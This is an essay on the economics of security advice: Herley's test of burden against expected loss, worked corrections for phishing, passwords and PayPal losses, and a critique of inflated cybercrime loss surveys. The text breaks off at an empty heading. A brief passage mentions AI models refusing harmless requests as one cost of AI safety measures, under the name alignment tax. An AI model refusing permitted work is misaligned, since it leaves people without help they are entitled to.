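# Why users reject security advice: the cost of security burdens, and whether AI safety measures will meet the same response

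## What security advice asks of people and how its worth can be judged

Security advice is any instruction, rule or warning that calls for effort to lower the risk of an attack on a computer or an account. Employers, banks, websites and browser makers all issue it, and people have ignored much of it for decades. Some researchers blame the users, some blame the tools, and others think that refusing is often sensible because following the advice is a greater burden than the attacks would be.

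### The attacks behind three common pieces of advice

For example, a customer opens an account at an online bank, and the sign-up page rejects their first password because it has no capital letter or digit. The bank then sends a tip about fraudulent emails, with instructions for checking a web address. A few days later, the browser interrupts the login with a full-page warning about the site's certificate. These demands concern different attacks, and obeying one does little against the others.

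A password protects an account only while nobody else can guess it. In an online guessing attack, the attacker tries passwords on the site's login page, and the site can stop this by limiting attempts. In an offline attack, the attacker has stolen the site's password database. A well-run site stores only scrambled ("hashed") versions of passwords, so the attacker has to scramble each guess and look for a match, but a modern machine can do this billions of times a second. According to the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the login standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a password has to be orders of magnitude more complex to survive offline guessing than online guessing.

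Requiring capital letters and digits in passwords slows guessing less than it should, because people meet the requirement in ways that attackers expect. NIST gives the example of a user who wanted "password" and settles for "Password1", or "Password1!" if the site also requires a symbol. Its standard now forbids such rules. A strong password also doesn't help when an attacker uses software to record keystrokes or tricks the owner into typing the password in the wrong place.

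That trick is phishing. The attacker sends a message, usually an email, that leads to a copy of a real site, and the victim logs in there. The tip about web addresses is meant to prevent this, but it is harder to follow than it sounds. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2009) lists some of the disguises. An attacker may replace the letter l with the digit 1, or put the bank's real name at the front of an address whose last part, which shows who controls it, belongs to somebody else. Genuine sites can have unexpected addresses too. Bank of Ireland, for example, ran its online banking at an address that did not contain the bank's name.

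Two-factor login limits the damage from a guessed or stolen password by requiring a second proof of identity, often a short code sent to the customer's phone. It does not stop all phishing, because an attacker can also collect the code through a fake page and immediately enter it on the real site.

The certificate warning addresses a different threat. Web traffic crosses machines that neither the customer nor the bank controls, such as the router in a café. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone who controls one of those machines reads the traffic, alters it or poses as the bank. HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol that carries web pages, encrypts the connection, but the browser could still be connected to the attacker instead of the bank. The site therefore also presents a certificate, a file in which an organisation the browser trusts confirms that a particular encryption key belongs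 to a particular web address. The browser checks the name, signature and expiry date, and shows a warning if any of them is wrong.

A failed certificate check can mean an attack, but it can also mean that the site's owner forgot to renew the certificate or installed one issued for a slightly different name. The customer has no easy way to tell which. A warning with no attack behind it is a false positive. Customers can also make the opposite mistake and take a valid certificate as proof that the site is honest. The certificate shows only that the connection goes to the address in the address bar, and a fraudster who registers a look-alike address can get a valid certificate for it.

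### Carelessness, bad tools or a bad bargain

One explanation for ignored advice is that users are careless or do not understand the danger. The best-known version is the computer scientist Edward Felten's saying that, offered dancing pigs or security, "users will pick dancing pigs every time". It appears in *How Does Java Security Stack Up?*, a part of Gary McGraw and Felten's 1999 book *Securing Java* that discusses ActiveX, a Microsoft system for running downloaded programs inside web pages. An ActiveX program got either full control of the visitor's computer or none, and a dialog box could leave that choice to the visitor. McGraw and Felten drew a conclusion about design from the saying, though it sounds contemptuous of users. They argued that, since most people will run an appealing program whatever the risk, software should not demand an instant security decision, and technical limits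 should back up human judgement.

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, thought that security mechanisms themselves caused much of the behaviour, such as choosing weak passwords, that security departments blamed on people not caring. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the history of the field, traces their study to the rising cost of password resets at the telecoms company BT. Adams and Sasse gathered 139 questionnaire responses, about half from employees of one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm.

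Half of the respondents admitted to writing passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may well be higher. One employee said that because the company demanded a new password every month, "I had to write it down". Others made up series such as name1, name2, name3, which satisfied the rule, but then mixed up the passwords and wrote those down as well. Some rules also clashed with the way people worked. The technology company insisted on individual passwords for group work, when the staff wanted shared ones. The construction firm had a departmental policy of group passwords even for personal material such as email, which its staff emphatically rejected. People who had got round one rule that seemed senseless to them tended to lose respect for the rest.

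Adams and Sasse found plenty of ignorance as well as usability problems. One employee thought a wife's maiden name was a safe password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it, which overlooks how password-cracking programs work. Many thought their user ID was a second password and tried to keep it secret too, which gave them more to memorize. Adams and Sasse partly blamed the security departments, which told staff as little as possible on the theory that knowledge helps attackers. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their passwords. A published reply, *Securing User Passwords*, found the article sensible but complained that it never explained how to create a password that is both memorable and hard to crack.

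Interviews and questionnaires like these are good evidence of the reasons people give, but they cannot show how many break-ins the written-down passwords caused. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the staff were reckless or had dropped a precaution that did nothing for them.

The cost explanation starts from that gap. It holds that people reject security advice because following it costs them more than it is worth. Herley set out this view in 2009, with a calculation that some advice costs more than the attacks it prevents. Teaching makes sense if users are ignorant, and redesign makes sense if the tools are bad. But if the advice costs more than it is worth, teaching people to follow it more faithfully makes them worse off, and whoever issued it should withdraw it or make it less burdensome.

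Some security professionals now hold a similar view. In November 2025, more than 80 of them signed an open letter in favour of retiring old advice, such as never scanning QR codes and regularly deleting cookies. They wanted people to concentrate on two-factor login, password managers and software updates. Bob Lord, a former security official at Yahoo who organised the letter, said one reason was that people do not have unlimited bandwidth, as CyberScoop reported in *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*. Researchers who interview employees call a similar limit the compliance budget. The campaign's Hacklore Newsletter adds that if attackers can intercept a site's traffic, the operator should repair the site rather than expect millions of visitors to change their habits. The letter is expert opinion, and it only partly supports the cost view, because the signatories still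 want people to do several things that take effort.

### Burden, loss and the two meanings of "externality"

To judge whether a piece of advice is worth following, one has to compare its burden (the time, effort and lost work it takes) with its benefit. The benefit is harder to estimate, because most people who skip a precaution suffer no harm.

The usual way to judge security advice is by expected loss, the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose that an attack hits one person in 200 each year and costs each victim $400. The expected loss is $2 per person per year, so advice that halves the risk is worth $1 a year to the average person. If following the advice takes an hour a year, it is worthwhile only for someone who values an hour at less than $1. This hypothetical example shows why even a frightening attack can justify very little effort when it is rare, since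 everybody bears the burden of the advice but only a few people suffer the harm.

Attacks cause direct losses, meaning the money taken from victims or their banks. Victims also lose time on phone calls and paperwork, and if the bank refunds the money, that time may be all they lose. Spillover harm is the harm that one person's insecurity causes to others, for instance when an attacker uses a neglected home computer to send spam, or reaches a company's customer records through one employee's weak password. A computer owner who weighs only their own gains and losses leaves this harm out.

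The word "externality" causes confusion here. Economists use it for a cost that falls on third parties, and in security they usually mean the harm that careless users cause other people. Herley uses it for the burden of following security advice, because he counts the effort people spend guarding against online crime as a cost that criminals impose on everyone else. As an example of such a cost, he cites a campaign of 350 million spam messages that brought in $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds of somebody's attention, the recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the US minimum wage, and the spammer paid none of it.

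Both uses of "externality" are defensible, but a large externality in Herley's sense is a reason to ask less of users, while in the usual sense it is a reason to ask more, even when the advice isn't worth following for the user's own sake. Calling the first "burden" and the second "spillover harm" avoids confusing them.

### Three claims inside the word "rational"

Writers who call the rejection of security advice rational may be making any of these claims:

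1. People weigh the costs and benefits of following the advice.
2. The choice they make is the best one for them.
3. The choice they make is the best one for everyone.

None of these claims implies the next. One manager told Adams and Sasse that hacking was not a problem because the manager had never seen any. That is a kind of weighing, but it rests on poor evidence, since intruders seldom reveal themselves. Another employee used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that they would be blamed if something went wrong. This may have been an excellent choice for him, but it was bad for his colleagues and for the company, which could no longer trust its records of who had done what. Someone who clicks through a warning out of laziness, without weighing anything, still benefits if the warning was a false positive.

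Experiments are well suited to testing whether people weigh costs and benefits, because the researcher can change the risk or the effort and see whether behaviour changes. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, built a simulated bank account that held real money, told participants their exact chance of losing it to a "hack", and offered two-factor login as protection. They also timed the logins and estimated what each participant's time was worth, so they could work out which choice would have paid better. The design therefore also tests the claim about the best choice for the individual, at least inside the game. They hypothesised that people respond to risk and cost in predictable ways but do not always choose what is best for them, a position between the careless user and the perfectly rational one.

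Logs of how often people dismiss browser warnings in everyday use show whether they still respond to the odds outside the laboratory, where nobody tells them what the odds are. Interviews add the reasons people give for their choices, which may or may not be the reasons they acted on.

Outside a game, whether ignoring advice is best for the individual depends less on how people think than on how often the attack happens, what the victim loses after any refund, how far the advice lowers the risk, and how long it takes to follow. Loss surveys and cost calculations supply some of these figures, and trials of the advice supply others. An error in any one of them can reverse the conclusion.

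The claim that security advice benefits everyone collectively is the hardest to test, because it includes harm that spills over to other people, who seldom trace it to its source. Researchers can use game theory to show how individually sensible choices can lead to a result that suits nobody, but not to measure how large the effect is in practice. Comparing organisations or countries with different policies comes closer to measuring it, if the groups are otherwise similar.

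The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because some AI safety measures also inconvenience people, as when a coding agent stops to request permission or a model refuses a harmless request. The alignment tax is the performance, money, speed or usefulness given up to make an AI system safer. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, warned in the 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that such losses hinder the adoption of safer methods, since customers can move to a competitor whose less aligned model does the job better.

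## Herley's calculation that advice costs more than the attacks it prevents

Security experts usually judge advice by whether it lowers the risk of an attack, a standard that almost any precaution meets. Herley argued in 2009 that advice should also save people more than their effort in following it is worth. He then tried to show that the usual advice on phishing, passwords and certificate warnings fails this test, in one case by a factor of more than a hundred.

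### The test and the price of an hour

The test puts the comparison of burden and expected loss into symbols. If a fraction p of users fall victim to an attack each year and each suffers harm H, the expected loss is p·H. Advice that lowers p by Δp, and costs the average user ΔCost a year in effort, is worthwhile only if

ΔCost < Δp·H

Some advice fails this test badly. If ΔCost is greater than p·H, the burden exceeds all the harm the attack does, so users would be better off putting up with the attack even if the advice worked perfectly.

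Whether security advice saves time depends heavily on how rare the attack is. Herley's opening example is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day, so advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves. The 10 hours a victim loses is the worst case, and it is 1/p times the average loss, where p is the share of users hit each year. That makes it 100 times the average in this example, and 270 times for phishing on the figures Herley used. He thought experts and users misunderstand each other because experts warn about the worst case while users care about what usually happens.

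Herley put a price on users' time so that he could compare effort with money. He valued the time of the roughly 180 million adults online in the United States at twice the minimum wage of $7.25, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, an hour from each of them is worth $2.6 billion, and a minute a day from each costs $15.9 billion a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the $14.50 is an assumption that could be too high or too low. It could be too high because people may not have been able to use a few scattered seconds for anything else. But *Rational Ignorance*, a sympathetic review of the paper on the Shostack + Friends Blog, pointed out that an interruption costs more than the seconds it lasts.

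Herley divided the costs of online bank fraud like this:

| | Money | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Gain | None they care about |
| Banks | Loss | Damaged reputation, support calls |
| Users who fall victim | Possible loss | Time spent sorting it out |
| Users who do not | None | Time spent learning and following advice |

Almost everybody belongs in the bottom row of the table. The money column adds up to zero because the attackers gain exactly what the banks and victims lose. The losses in the other column benefit nobody, and they can easily be larger. Wells Fargo, for example, had 48 million customers. If one in ten needed an agent's help to reset a password, at $10 each time, the bank would spend $48 million, not far below Herley's estimate of what phishers stole from the whole country in a year.

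### Phishing: a minute a day against two minutes a year

Herley had more data on phishing than on any other case. He and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio had earlier estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million users. Estimates of this kind are unreliable, so it matters how wrong this one could be before the argument fails.

Herley calculated that 33 cents pays for 2.6 minutes of a user's time (the division gives about 2.7), and concluded that advice against phishing should take no more than that each year. But he used a wage of $7.25 an hour here and $14.50 elsewhere. At $14.50, the limit is only 1.4 minutes.

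His other calculation starts from victims' time. He assumed that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and that each wastes 10 hours sorting it out, which averages 2.22 minutes per user. If people spent a minute a day reading web addresses, they would give up 365 minutes a year to save at most 2.22, or 164 times as much time as phishing takes from them. The advice would cost $15.9 billion a year, while the victims' lost time is worth $96 million. This arithmetic is correct. But he also calculated that advice that halves the risk of phishing should take users no more than 0.36 seconds a day. The correct limit is 0.18 seconds, because 0.36 seconds is the limit for advice that removes the risk entirely.

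Correcting the wage and the daily limit strengthens his case. Another correction weakens it: he never added the stolen money to the victims' time, although his own definition of harm includes both. With time at $14.50 an hour, the break-even times in minutes per user per year are:

| Harm counted | Advice stops all phishing | Advice stops half |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Victims' time | 2.2 | 1.1 |
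| Both | 3.6 | 1.8 |

A minute a day is about 100 times the largest of these figures. Even if the loss estimates were ten times too low, the time spent checking web addresses would still be worth about ten times the losses it could prevent.

The minute is a weaker point, because Herley simply assumed it. He had some reason to think the burden was heavy, since users who wanted to follow the advice properly had a lot to learn. Each new phishing trick had produced another rule, and the rules had exceptions. For example, amazon.co.uk belonged to Amazon, but bankofthewest.co.uk did not belong to Bank of the West. But a user could instead check the address only before typing a password into a page opened from an email link. Doing this once a week, for three seconds each time, takes 2.6 minutes a year. That is worth doing if it defeats all phishing (the limit is 3.6 minutes) but not quite worth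 doing if it defeats half (1.8 minutes). The phishing case is therefore a strong argument against advice that takes a lot of effort, but the simplest version of the same advice roughly breaks even.

### Passwords and the PayPal figure

Herley listed seven common password rules. Three concern strength: a password should be long, mix character types and avoid dictionary words. The other four tell users not to write a password down, share it or use it on more than one site, and to change it often. He and Florêncio had found that a typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, each used on 3.9 sites. Their data came from half a million web users, according to *A fresh perspective on internet security* (Gantenbein, 2011), an article that Microsoft supplied. Obeying the rule against reuse would mean remembering 3.9 times as many passwords.

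He then asked what each rule prevents. On a site that limits login attempts, a six-digit PIN can be enough to stop online guessing. A password on a slip of paper in a wallet is exposed only to people who can get at the wallet. Changing a password regularly helps only if a change happens after someone steals the password and before they use it. Neither strong passwords nor the rules against writing them down and sharing them help against phishing or keystroke-logging software.

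Herley's treatment of password reuse is the least convincing. Separate passwords help when an attacker learns the password for one site and tries it on another. Herley thought this could happen only if the user had been phished or a rogue employee had stolen the password, and he called the reduction in risk minor. Although he mentioned offline attacks in the same part of the paper, he left out outsiders who steal a site's whole password database. Separate passwords would protect a user's other accounts from these thieves.

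No one had data on how many accounts attackers broke into because of a weak, reused or written-down password, so Herley looked for an upper limit. He used an interview in which Michael Barrett, PayPal's chief information security officer, put the company's "total fraud number" at 41 basis points (hundredths of a percent). From this he derived losses of "0.49% of Paypal's revenue, or $8.8 million". That is about 13 cents for each of PayPal's 70 million active users, or one minute's pay at the minimum wage. He concluded that all the security advice PayPal gave in a year should take no more than a minute of each user's time.

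The 0.49% should presumably have been 0.41%, but the bigger mistake was to take it as a share of revenue. eBay, which then owned PayPal, reported a "transaction loss rate" of 0.41% for the last quarter of 2006 and defined it as fraud and protection-programme losses relative to total payment volume. That volume is all the money that passes through the system, and PayPal keeps only a small part of it as revenue. Barrett almost certainly meant the 0.41%, because the same count of 133 million PayPal accounts appears in both eBay's results and the introduction to the interview, Computer Weekly's *PayPal security measures help stamp out fraud*.

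Multiplying each quarter's payment volume in 2006 by its loss rate gives total losses of $126.4 million for the year. eBay reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had set aside the same amount for transaction losses that year.

By the time Herley was writing, PayPal's loss rate had fallen but its volume had grown. eBay (2008) reported a volume of about $58 billion over the four quarters to September 2008, with loss rates between 0.24% and 0.29%, which implies losses of roughly $156 million. That is almost 18 times Herley's figure of $8.8 million, and about $2.40 for each of the 65.3 million active accounts. The break-even time is about 10 minutes a year at $14.50 an hour, or 20 minutes at the minimum wage he used for this case.

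So the one-minute limit was far too low. The corrected limit of ten minutes a year is still generous, because the $156 million covers every kind of fraud on PayPal as well as payments under its protection programmes. Barrett would not tell Computer Weekly how much of the total came from phishing, but said that it "isn't very high on that list". Ten minutes a year is less than two seconds a day. That may be enough to think up and remember one good password, but it is surely not enough to replace it every month. Nobody had measured the burden of the seven rules, though, so we can't tell from the PayPal figures whether the burden of the rules as a whole exceeds their benefit.

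Herley also argued that customers who expect a refund gain little by protecting the bank's money, whatever the size of the losses. American banks generally promised to refund stolen money in full. Under a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation E, a customer who reported an unauthorised electronic transfer within two days could lose no more than $50, even if they had written the PIN on the card. This explains well why customers don't bother with precautions, but it doesn't show that the precautions are worthless, since the bank still loses the money and may recover it from customers through fees.

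### Certificate warnings: "100%" false positives

For certificate warnings, Herley argued that p is close to zero. He found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Judging by PhishTank, a public database of reported phishing pages, phishers rarely used certificates, and the few who did had valid ones. They had worked out that having no certificate was safer than setting off a warning. Almost all the warnings people saw therefore came from legitimate sites, and he wrote that "to a good approximation" 100% of them were false positives.

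He added that the protection was incomplete because most people reached PayPal by searching for it or by typing the address without "https". Their first request then travelled unencrypted, so an attacker who controlled the router could send them to a look-alike site with a valid certificate, and the browser would show no warning.

Herley's claim about false positives plausibly describes what ordinary users saw. But nobody had counted the attacks, and a successful warning leaves little evidence, because someone who turns back from a real man-in-the-middle attack has no loss to report and probably never learns of the attack. The warnings may also be one reason the attacks were so rare. Herley conceded part of this when he wrote that even if all certificate errors were false positives, browsers could not do without certificates. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that people who had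 seen only false alarms had no reason to treat the next warning as an emergency. Browser makers later recorded what users do when they see these warnings.

### Weaknesses in the argument

All these calculations use averages, which may describe few actual users. The owner of a small firm might have a 1% chance each year of losing $50,000 from a business account that the bank will not refund. The expected loss is $500 a year, which is worth 34 hours at $14.50 an hour. If a minute of care a day, or about six hours a year, halved that risk, the saving would be worth almost three times the time spent. This example is invented, but corporate accounts did lack the guarantees that consumers had, and a commenter on Shostack + Friends Blog noted that attacks on them had already led to lawsuits. Herley's formula allows for such cases, since a different p or H gives a different answer. But the claim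 that users are right to reject this advice can then be true of most people and badly wrong for others, who may not know which group they are in.

A subtler problem is that the victimisation rate already reflects the precautions people take. If phishing catches 0.37% of users when many of them check web addresses, it would catch more if they stopped. The total harm from an attack therefore limits what *additional* care could save, but is a much weaker guide to the value of the care people already take. For phishing, this probably doesn't justify spending a minute a day checking addresses. Even counting both stolen money and lost time, that minute would be worthwhile only if more than a third of unprotected users fell victim every year. Herley also pointed out that most users ignored the advice on password strength and reuse "without apparent ill effect", so obedience to that advice can't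 have kept the losses low.

Other people's precautions may well have kept losses low, however. Barrett told Computer Weekly that PayPal's losses were low because of its fraud models, and that it was asking email providers to discard any message that claimed to come from PayPal but lacked its digital signature. Defences like these require no effort from the customer, which fits Herley's preferences, but his figures apply only as long as somebody else maintains them.

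Herley's argument is weakest where it treats users' behaviour as evidence. He wrote that if observed behaviour "forms the scales", users have decided that the cost is far too great for the benefit. That doesn't show they decided correctly, because people who ignored all advice, good or bad, would behave the same way. Users could also hardly have known that 0.37% of them fall for phishing, when Herley himself complained that experts lacked this sort of data for most attacks. He had a separate calculation to support his case on phishing, but for most of the password rules there were no figures for either the burden or the benefit, so he relied heavily on users' refusal as evidence.

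In a later article, *More is Not the Answer* (2014), Herley allowed that users might be mistaken about the costs and benefits, but thought that "this hardly matters". No one can force consumers to comply, so their judgement is "the final court of appeal". That is sound advice for anyone who has to persuade them, but users still can't learn from it whether they have judged well. It also means giving up the claim, one of the three about rationality, that their choice is the best one for them.

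The formula also omits spillover harm to people other than the owner. Patrick Sweeney, a commenter on Shostack + Friends Blog, objected that counting only the owner's costs skews the result, and economists have built models of the omitted harm.

### Herley's proposals

The paper's title suggests a more hostile view of security advice than the text supports. Herley wrote that "much, or even most of it is beneficial", and that strong passwords are better than weak ones. He added a note that he was not encouraging anyone to ignore security policies. He objected to how much the advice costs users to follow. Two years later he was more cautious still, and told Gantenbein it was "unclear" whether a strong password's benefit outweighed its cost. This later view is a fairer summary of the password evidence than the claim that rejecting such advice is "entirely rational".

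Herley first wanted data on how many people each attack harms, because without it nobody can say how much effort a precaution is worth. The burden on users should then be proportional to the number of victims, which may mean that no advice is worthwhile against very rare attacks.

Security advice is a better use of people's time when it reaches only those at risk. Herley's best example was a programme by Carnegie Mellon University and an industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group. When someone discovered a phishing page, the programme replaced it with a lesson about phishing, so only people who had just clicked on a fraudulent link saw the lesson. Because p in the formula is much higher for this group than for the general population, a lesson of a few minutes can prevent losses greater than the value of the time it takes.

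Herley also wanted experts to withdraw old advice and rank what remained. The US government's computer emergency team offered 51 security tips at the time, each leading to at least a page of text. No user could follow them all, and the list wasn't ranked by importance, so users had to guess which tips mattered. Herley compared the buildup of advice to overgrazing on a common pasture. Each adviser asks users for a little more effort but doesn't bear the burden. An adviser who removes a tip gains nothing and may be blamed if an attack follows.

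The Shostack review suggested insuring people instead of instructing them. If phishing costs 33 cents per person per year, an insurer could charge everybody a dollar a year and still make a good profit. Herley replied in the comments that he found pooling the risk "very promising", and described his paper as "just an initial stab" at showing that the trade-off was wrong. Bank refunds already work somewhat like this, although they don't cover the 10 hours a victim loses.

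### Doing better with the same effort

In *More is Not the Answer*, Herley argued that users had no spare attention to give to security, because advertisers, news sites and software makers were already competing for all of it. He was responding to the many designers who hoped that clearer warnings or cleverer password meters would get users to spend more time on security. Even small demands add up across users. If two billion people spend five seconds a day typing passwords, they use up 1,389 working years every day, so any replacement that takes longer imposes an enormous burden.

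Herley therefore proposed that security advice should be "effort-neutral", meaning that anyone who asks users for more effort in one place should say where they can save it in another. This is a sensible discipline for people who had been treating users' time as free, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2009 test. A new precaution that saves more than it costs is worth adopting even if no other precaution is dropped, unless users have no effort left to give. Herley believed they had none, a claim about people's behaviour that interviews and experiments can test but his arithmetic cannot.

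Some effort can move from users to the companies that hold their accounts. Herley's main example is defending against offline guessing. Sites can make every user choose a password strong enough to survive it, but the total effort grows in proportion to the number of users. Alternatively, a site can protect its file of hashed passwords properly, or store the passwords in a way that makes an offline attack no more effective than an online one. Engineers do that work once, and it barely grows as users join. Herley thought that asking users for passwords that withstand online guessing was a good use of their effort, but that asking for passwords that also withstand offline guessing was "largely futile".

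He also wanted advice to reflect what an account is worth. The same browser and warnings protect both investment portfolios and throwaway email addresses, but most advice suits high-value accounts like the portfolios. Herley admitted that experts lacked good tools for deciding which precautions someone could safely skip on a low-value account.

*Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* (2014), which Herley wrote with Florêncio and the computer scientist Paul van Oorschot, treats all of a person's accounts as one portfolio and looks for the way of assigning passwords that minimises the sum of expected losses and effort. In its model, a strategy that rules out weak passwords or reuse is not the best one. It is better to share a password among valuable accounts that are unlikely to leak, and to keep those accounts separate from unimportant ones that may well leak.

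A made-up example shows why. Suppose a bank password has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, and a leak would cost the account's owner $1,000. Each of two hobby forum passwords has a 5% chance of leaking, at a cost of $5, and an attacker who gets one password tries it everywhere. With three separate passwords, the expected loss is $1 for the bank and 25 cents for each forum. If the bank shares a password with one forum, a leak at the forum exposes the bank account too, and the expected loss on the pair rises from $1.25 to about $51. If the two forums share a password instead, the expected loss on that pair rises from 50 cents to 98 cents. At $14.50 an hour, the extra 48 cents is worth two minutes. Anyone who would spend more than two minutes a year remembering or resetting a second forum password is better off reusing the first.

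This is a more careful version of the 2009 argument. It accounts for the risk of password reuse, which Herley had nearly dismissed, and still finds reuse reasonable for some accounts. It also replaces his general conclusion about users with a choice that depends on the account. The calculation requires leak probabilities that hardly anyone knows, but people can often tell which of two sites matters more and which looks better run, which is enough to group accounts roughly. In a later article about passwords in organisations, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot objected to telling people to make all their passwords "as strong as possible", because that slogan assumes users' effort is infinite.

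## Surveys of cybercrime losses and how they are used

Herley's test requires an estimate of the harm attacks do, and published estimates differ enormously. He put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, while security companies and public officials have put the worldwide cost of cybercrime in the trillions. Many such estimates come from surveys that ask people or firms what they lost and scale up the answers. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley examined these surveys and concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings".

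### How one answer can add $10 billion

Crime losses are harder to estimate from a survey than election results, because every vote counts the same, while most people lose little or nothing to crime and a few lose a great deal. A pollster can predict an election from 1,000 interviews, but a sample of that size is less reliable for something as concentrated as wealth. The richest 1% of American households own about a third of the country's wealth, and a sample of 1,000 households would include only about ten of them. If those ten are unusual, the estimate of total wealth will be wrong, however well the sample represents the population.

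Florêncio and Herley described this with a Pareto distribution, a standard model of very unequal quantities. In their version, the top fraction P of the population holds a share W of the total:

W = P^((α−2)/(α−1))

The closer α is to 2, the larger the share held by the top few. American wealth fits an α of 2.32, which means the top 1% hold 33% of it. Cybercrime losses are even more concentrated. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, the average loss was $857 but the median was $200, which implies that 1% of the victims suffered 59% of the losses.

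Mistakes and lies push loss estimates up because nobody can report a loss below zero, but there is no limit to how much a person can exaggerate. The "sex" in the paper's title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones, which is impossible if the numbers of men and women are equal. A few men who claim 100 or 200 partners account for most of the gap. Sex researchers can find such errors by comparing men's answers with women's, but cybercrime researchers usually have nothing to compare a victim's answer with.

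Surveys of rare crimes also get very few useful answers. If a crime affects 2% of people, a survey of 1,000 will find about 20 victims. If losses are as concentrated as wealth, one of those victims will account for about half of the estimated total. The research firm Javelin surveyed 4,000 people about identity theft, and Florêncio and Herley estimate that its phishing figures were based on the answers of three respondents.

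The researcher then scales up the answers. When 1,000 respondents stand for 200 million people, every dollar reported adds $200,000 to the total. One person who falsely reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion. A false report of $7,500 lost to phishing adds $1.5 billion, which is 25 times Herley's estimate for the whole country.

Something close to this happened in 2006, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed about 4,900 people on identity theft. It estimated losses of $15.6 billion after discarding two answers that would have added $37.3 billion. One of them was apparently a claim of $999,999 for "theft of intellectual property". With both answers included, the estimate would have been $52.9 billion, between the commission's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008.

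Florêncio and Herley advised readers to disregard any estimate published without a median or some other measure of concentration. The US Department of Justice had surveyed 56,480 people about identity theft, and Florêncio and Herley calculated that it would have needed more than a million to estimate phishing losses as accurately as it estimated card fraud.

### McAfee's trillion dollars

The best-known total of that period was $1 trillion a year, from the antivirus company McAfee. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) traced its origin for the news organisation ProPublica. McAfee had commissioned a survey of about 1,000 executives, who estimated that in 2008 their firms lost an average of $4.6 million each in intellectual property. Researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped write the report, which contained no worldwide total.

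The $1 trillion estimate appeared only in McAfee's press release. A McAfee spokesman told ProPublica that a group of the company's technology, marketing and sales officials had multiplied the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. That implies roughly 200,000 companies, and a few executives' guesses could have changed the average substantially. Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue researchers, saw a draft of the release and raised concerns before it was published. Another, Eugene Spafford, was "really kind of appalled" when he saw the number in the news.

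President Obama used the figure four months later in his first major speech on cybersecurity, and his administration's policy review cited the press release in a footnote. In 2012 General Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, quoted the figure while urging Congress to pass cybersecurity legislation. Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, the main sponsors of a Senate bill on voluntary security standards and information sharing, used it too.

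Alexander also cited an estimate of $250 billion a year for intellectual property stolen from American companies, which he credited to the security firm Symantec. Nobody could say who had first calculated the figure. Symantec had taken it from elsewhere, and tracing its sources led through the FBI, the Justice Department and the US Trade Representative to a Chamber of Commerce paper, which credited the FBI.

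McAfee later sponsored a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its researchers estimated the worldwide loss at $100 billion to $500 billion, according to TechZone360's *McAfee-Sponsored CSIS Study Links Cybercrime to Job Loss* (2013). The top of that range is half the earlier $1 trillion figure.

### From $3 trillion to $12 trillion

A more recent figure, $10.5 trillion for 2025, is a projection by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, not a survey result. According to Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026), which the firm publishes, the forecasters have been "compounding upward" from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Damages To Cost The World $8 Trillion USD in 2023* (2022), a press release for a report sponsored by a security vendor, gives a growth rate of 15% a year,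 which turns $6 trillion into $10.5 trillion in four years. The firm now expects growth of 2.5% a year, from $10.8 trillion in 2026 to $12.2 trillion in 2031.

The estimate therefore depends on the $3 trillion figure. The CyberCrime & Doing Time blog post *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* (2021) traces that figure to a Microsoft post that credited the World Economic Forum. In 2014, the forum and the consultancy McKinsey published a report on what might happen by 2020 if attackers outpaced defenders. They warned that "a wave of new regulations and corporate policies could slow innovation", at a total cost of around $3 trillion. McKinsey's *Risk and responsibility in a hyperconnected world* also describes the sum as the total effect of slower innovation.

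The $3 trillion was a possible loss over about six years, largely from the reaction to attacks. Cybersecurity Ventures treated it as one year's damage from crime. It then doubled the figure for 2021, according to the blog, because the number of internet users was due to double. The figure came from a warning about how expensive security measures might become, but it was now being used to argue for buying more of them.

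The total has since reached European law-making. The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity* (2020), a report by the European Commission's scientists, puts the cost of cybercrime in 2020 at €5.5 trillion, double that of 2015, "according to some projections". It calls this the largest transfer of wealth in history and more profitable than the trade in all major illegal drugs. Braue's *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (2025), written for Cybersecurity Ventures, makes the same two comparisons, so the scientists very probably took the figure from that firm and converted it into euros.

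In 2022 the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets compulsory security requirements for products with digital elements. The Commission's *New EU cybersecurity rules to ensure more secure hardware and software products* (2022) cited the €5.5 trillion figure for cybercrime losses and credited it to the Joint Research Centre. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity* page calls it an "estimate by the European Commission". The figure is not evidence for the law, though the law may still be a good one, and it puts the work on manufacturers, as Herley would prefer.

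### Losses and the cost of defence

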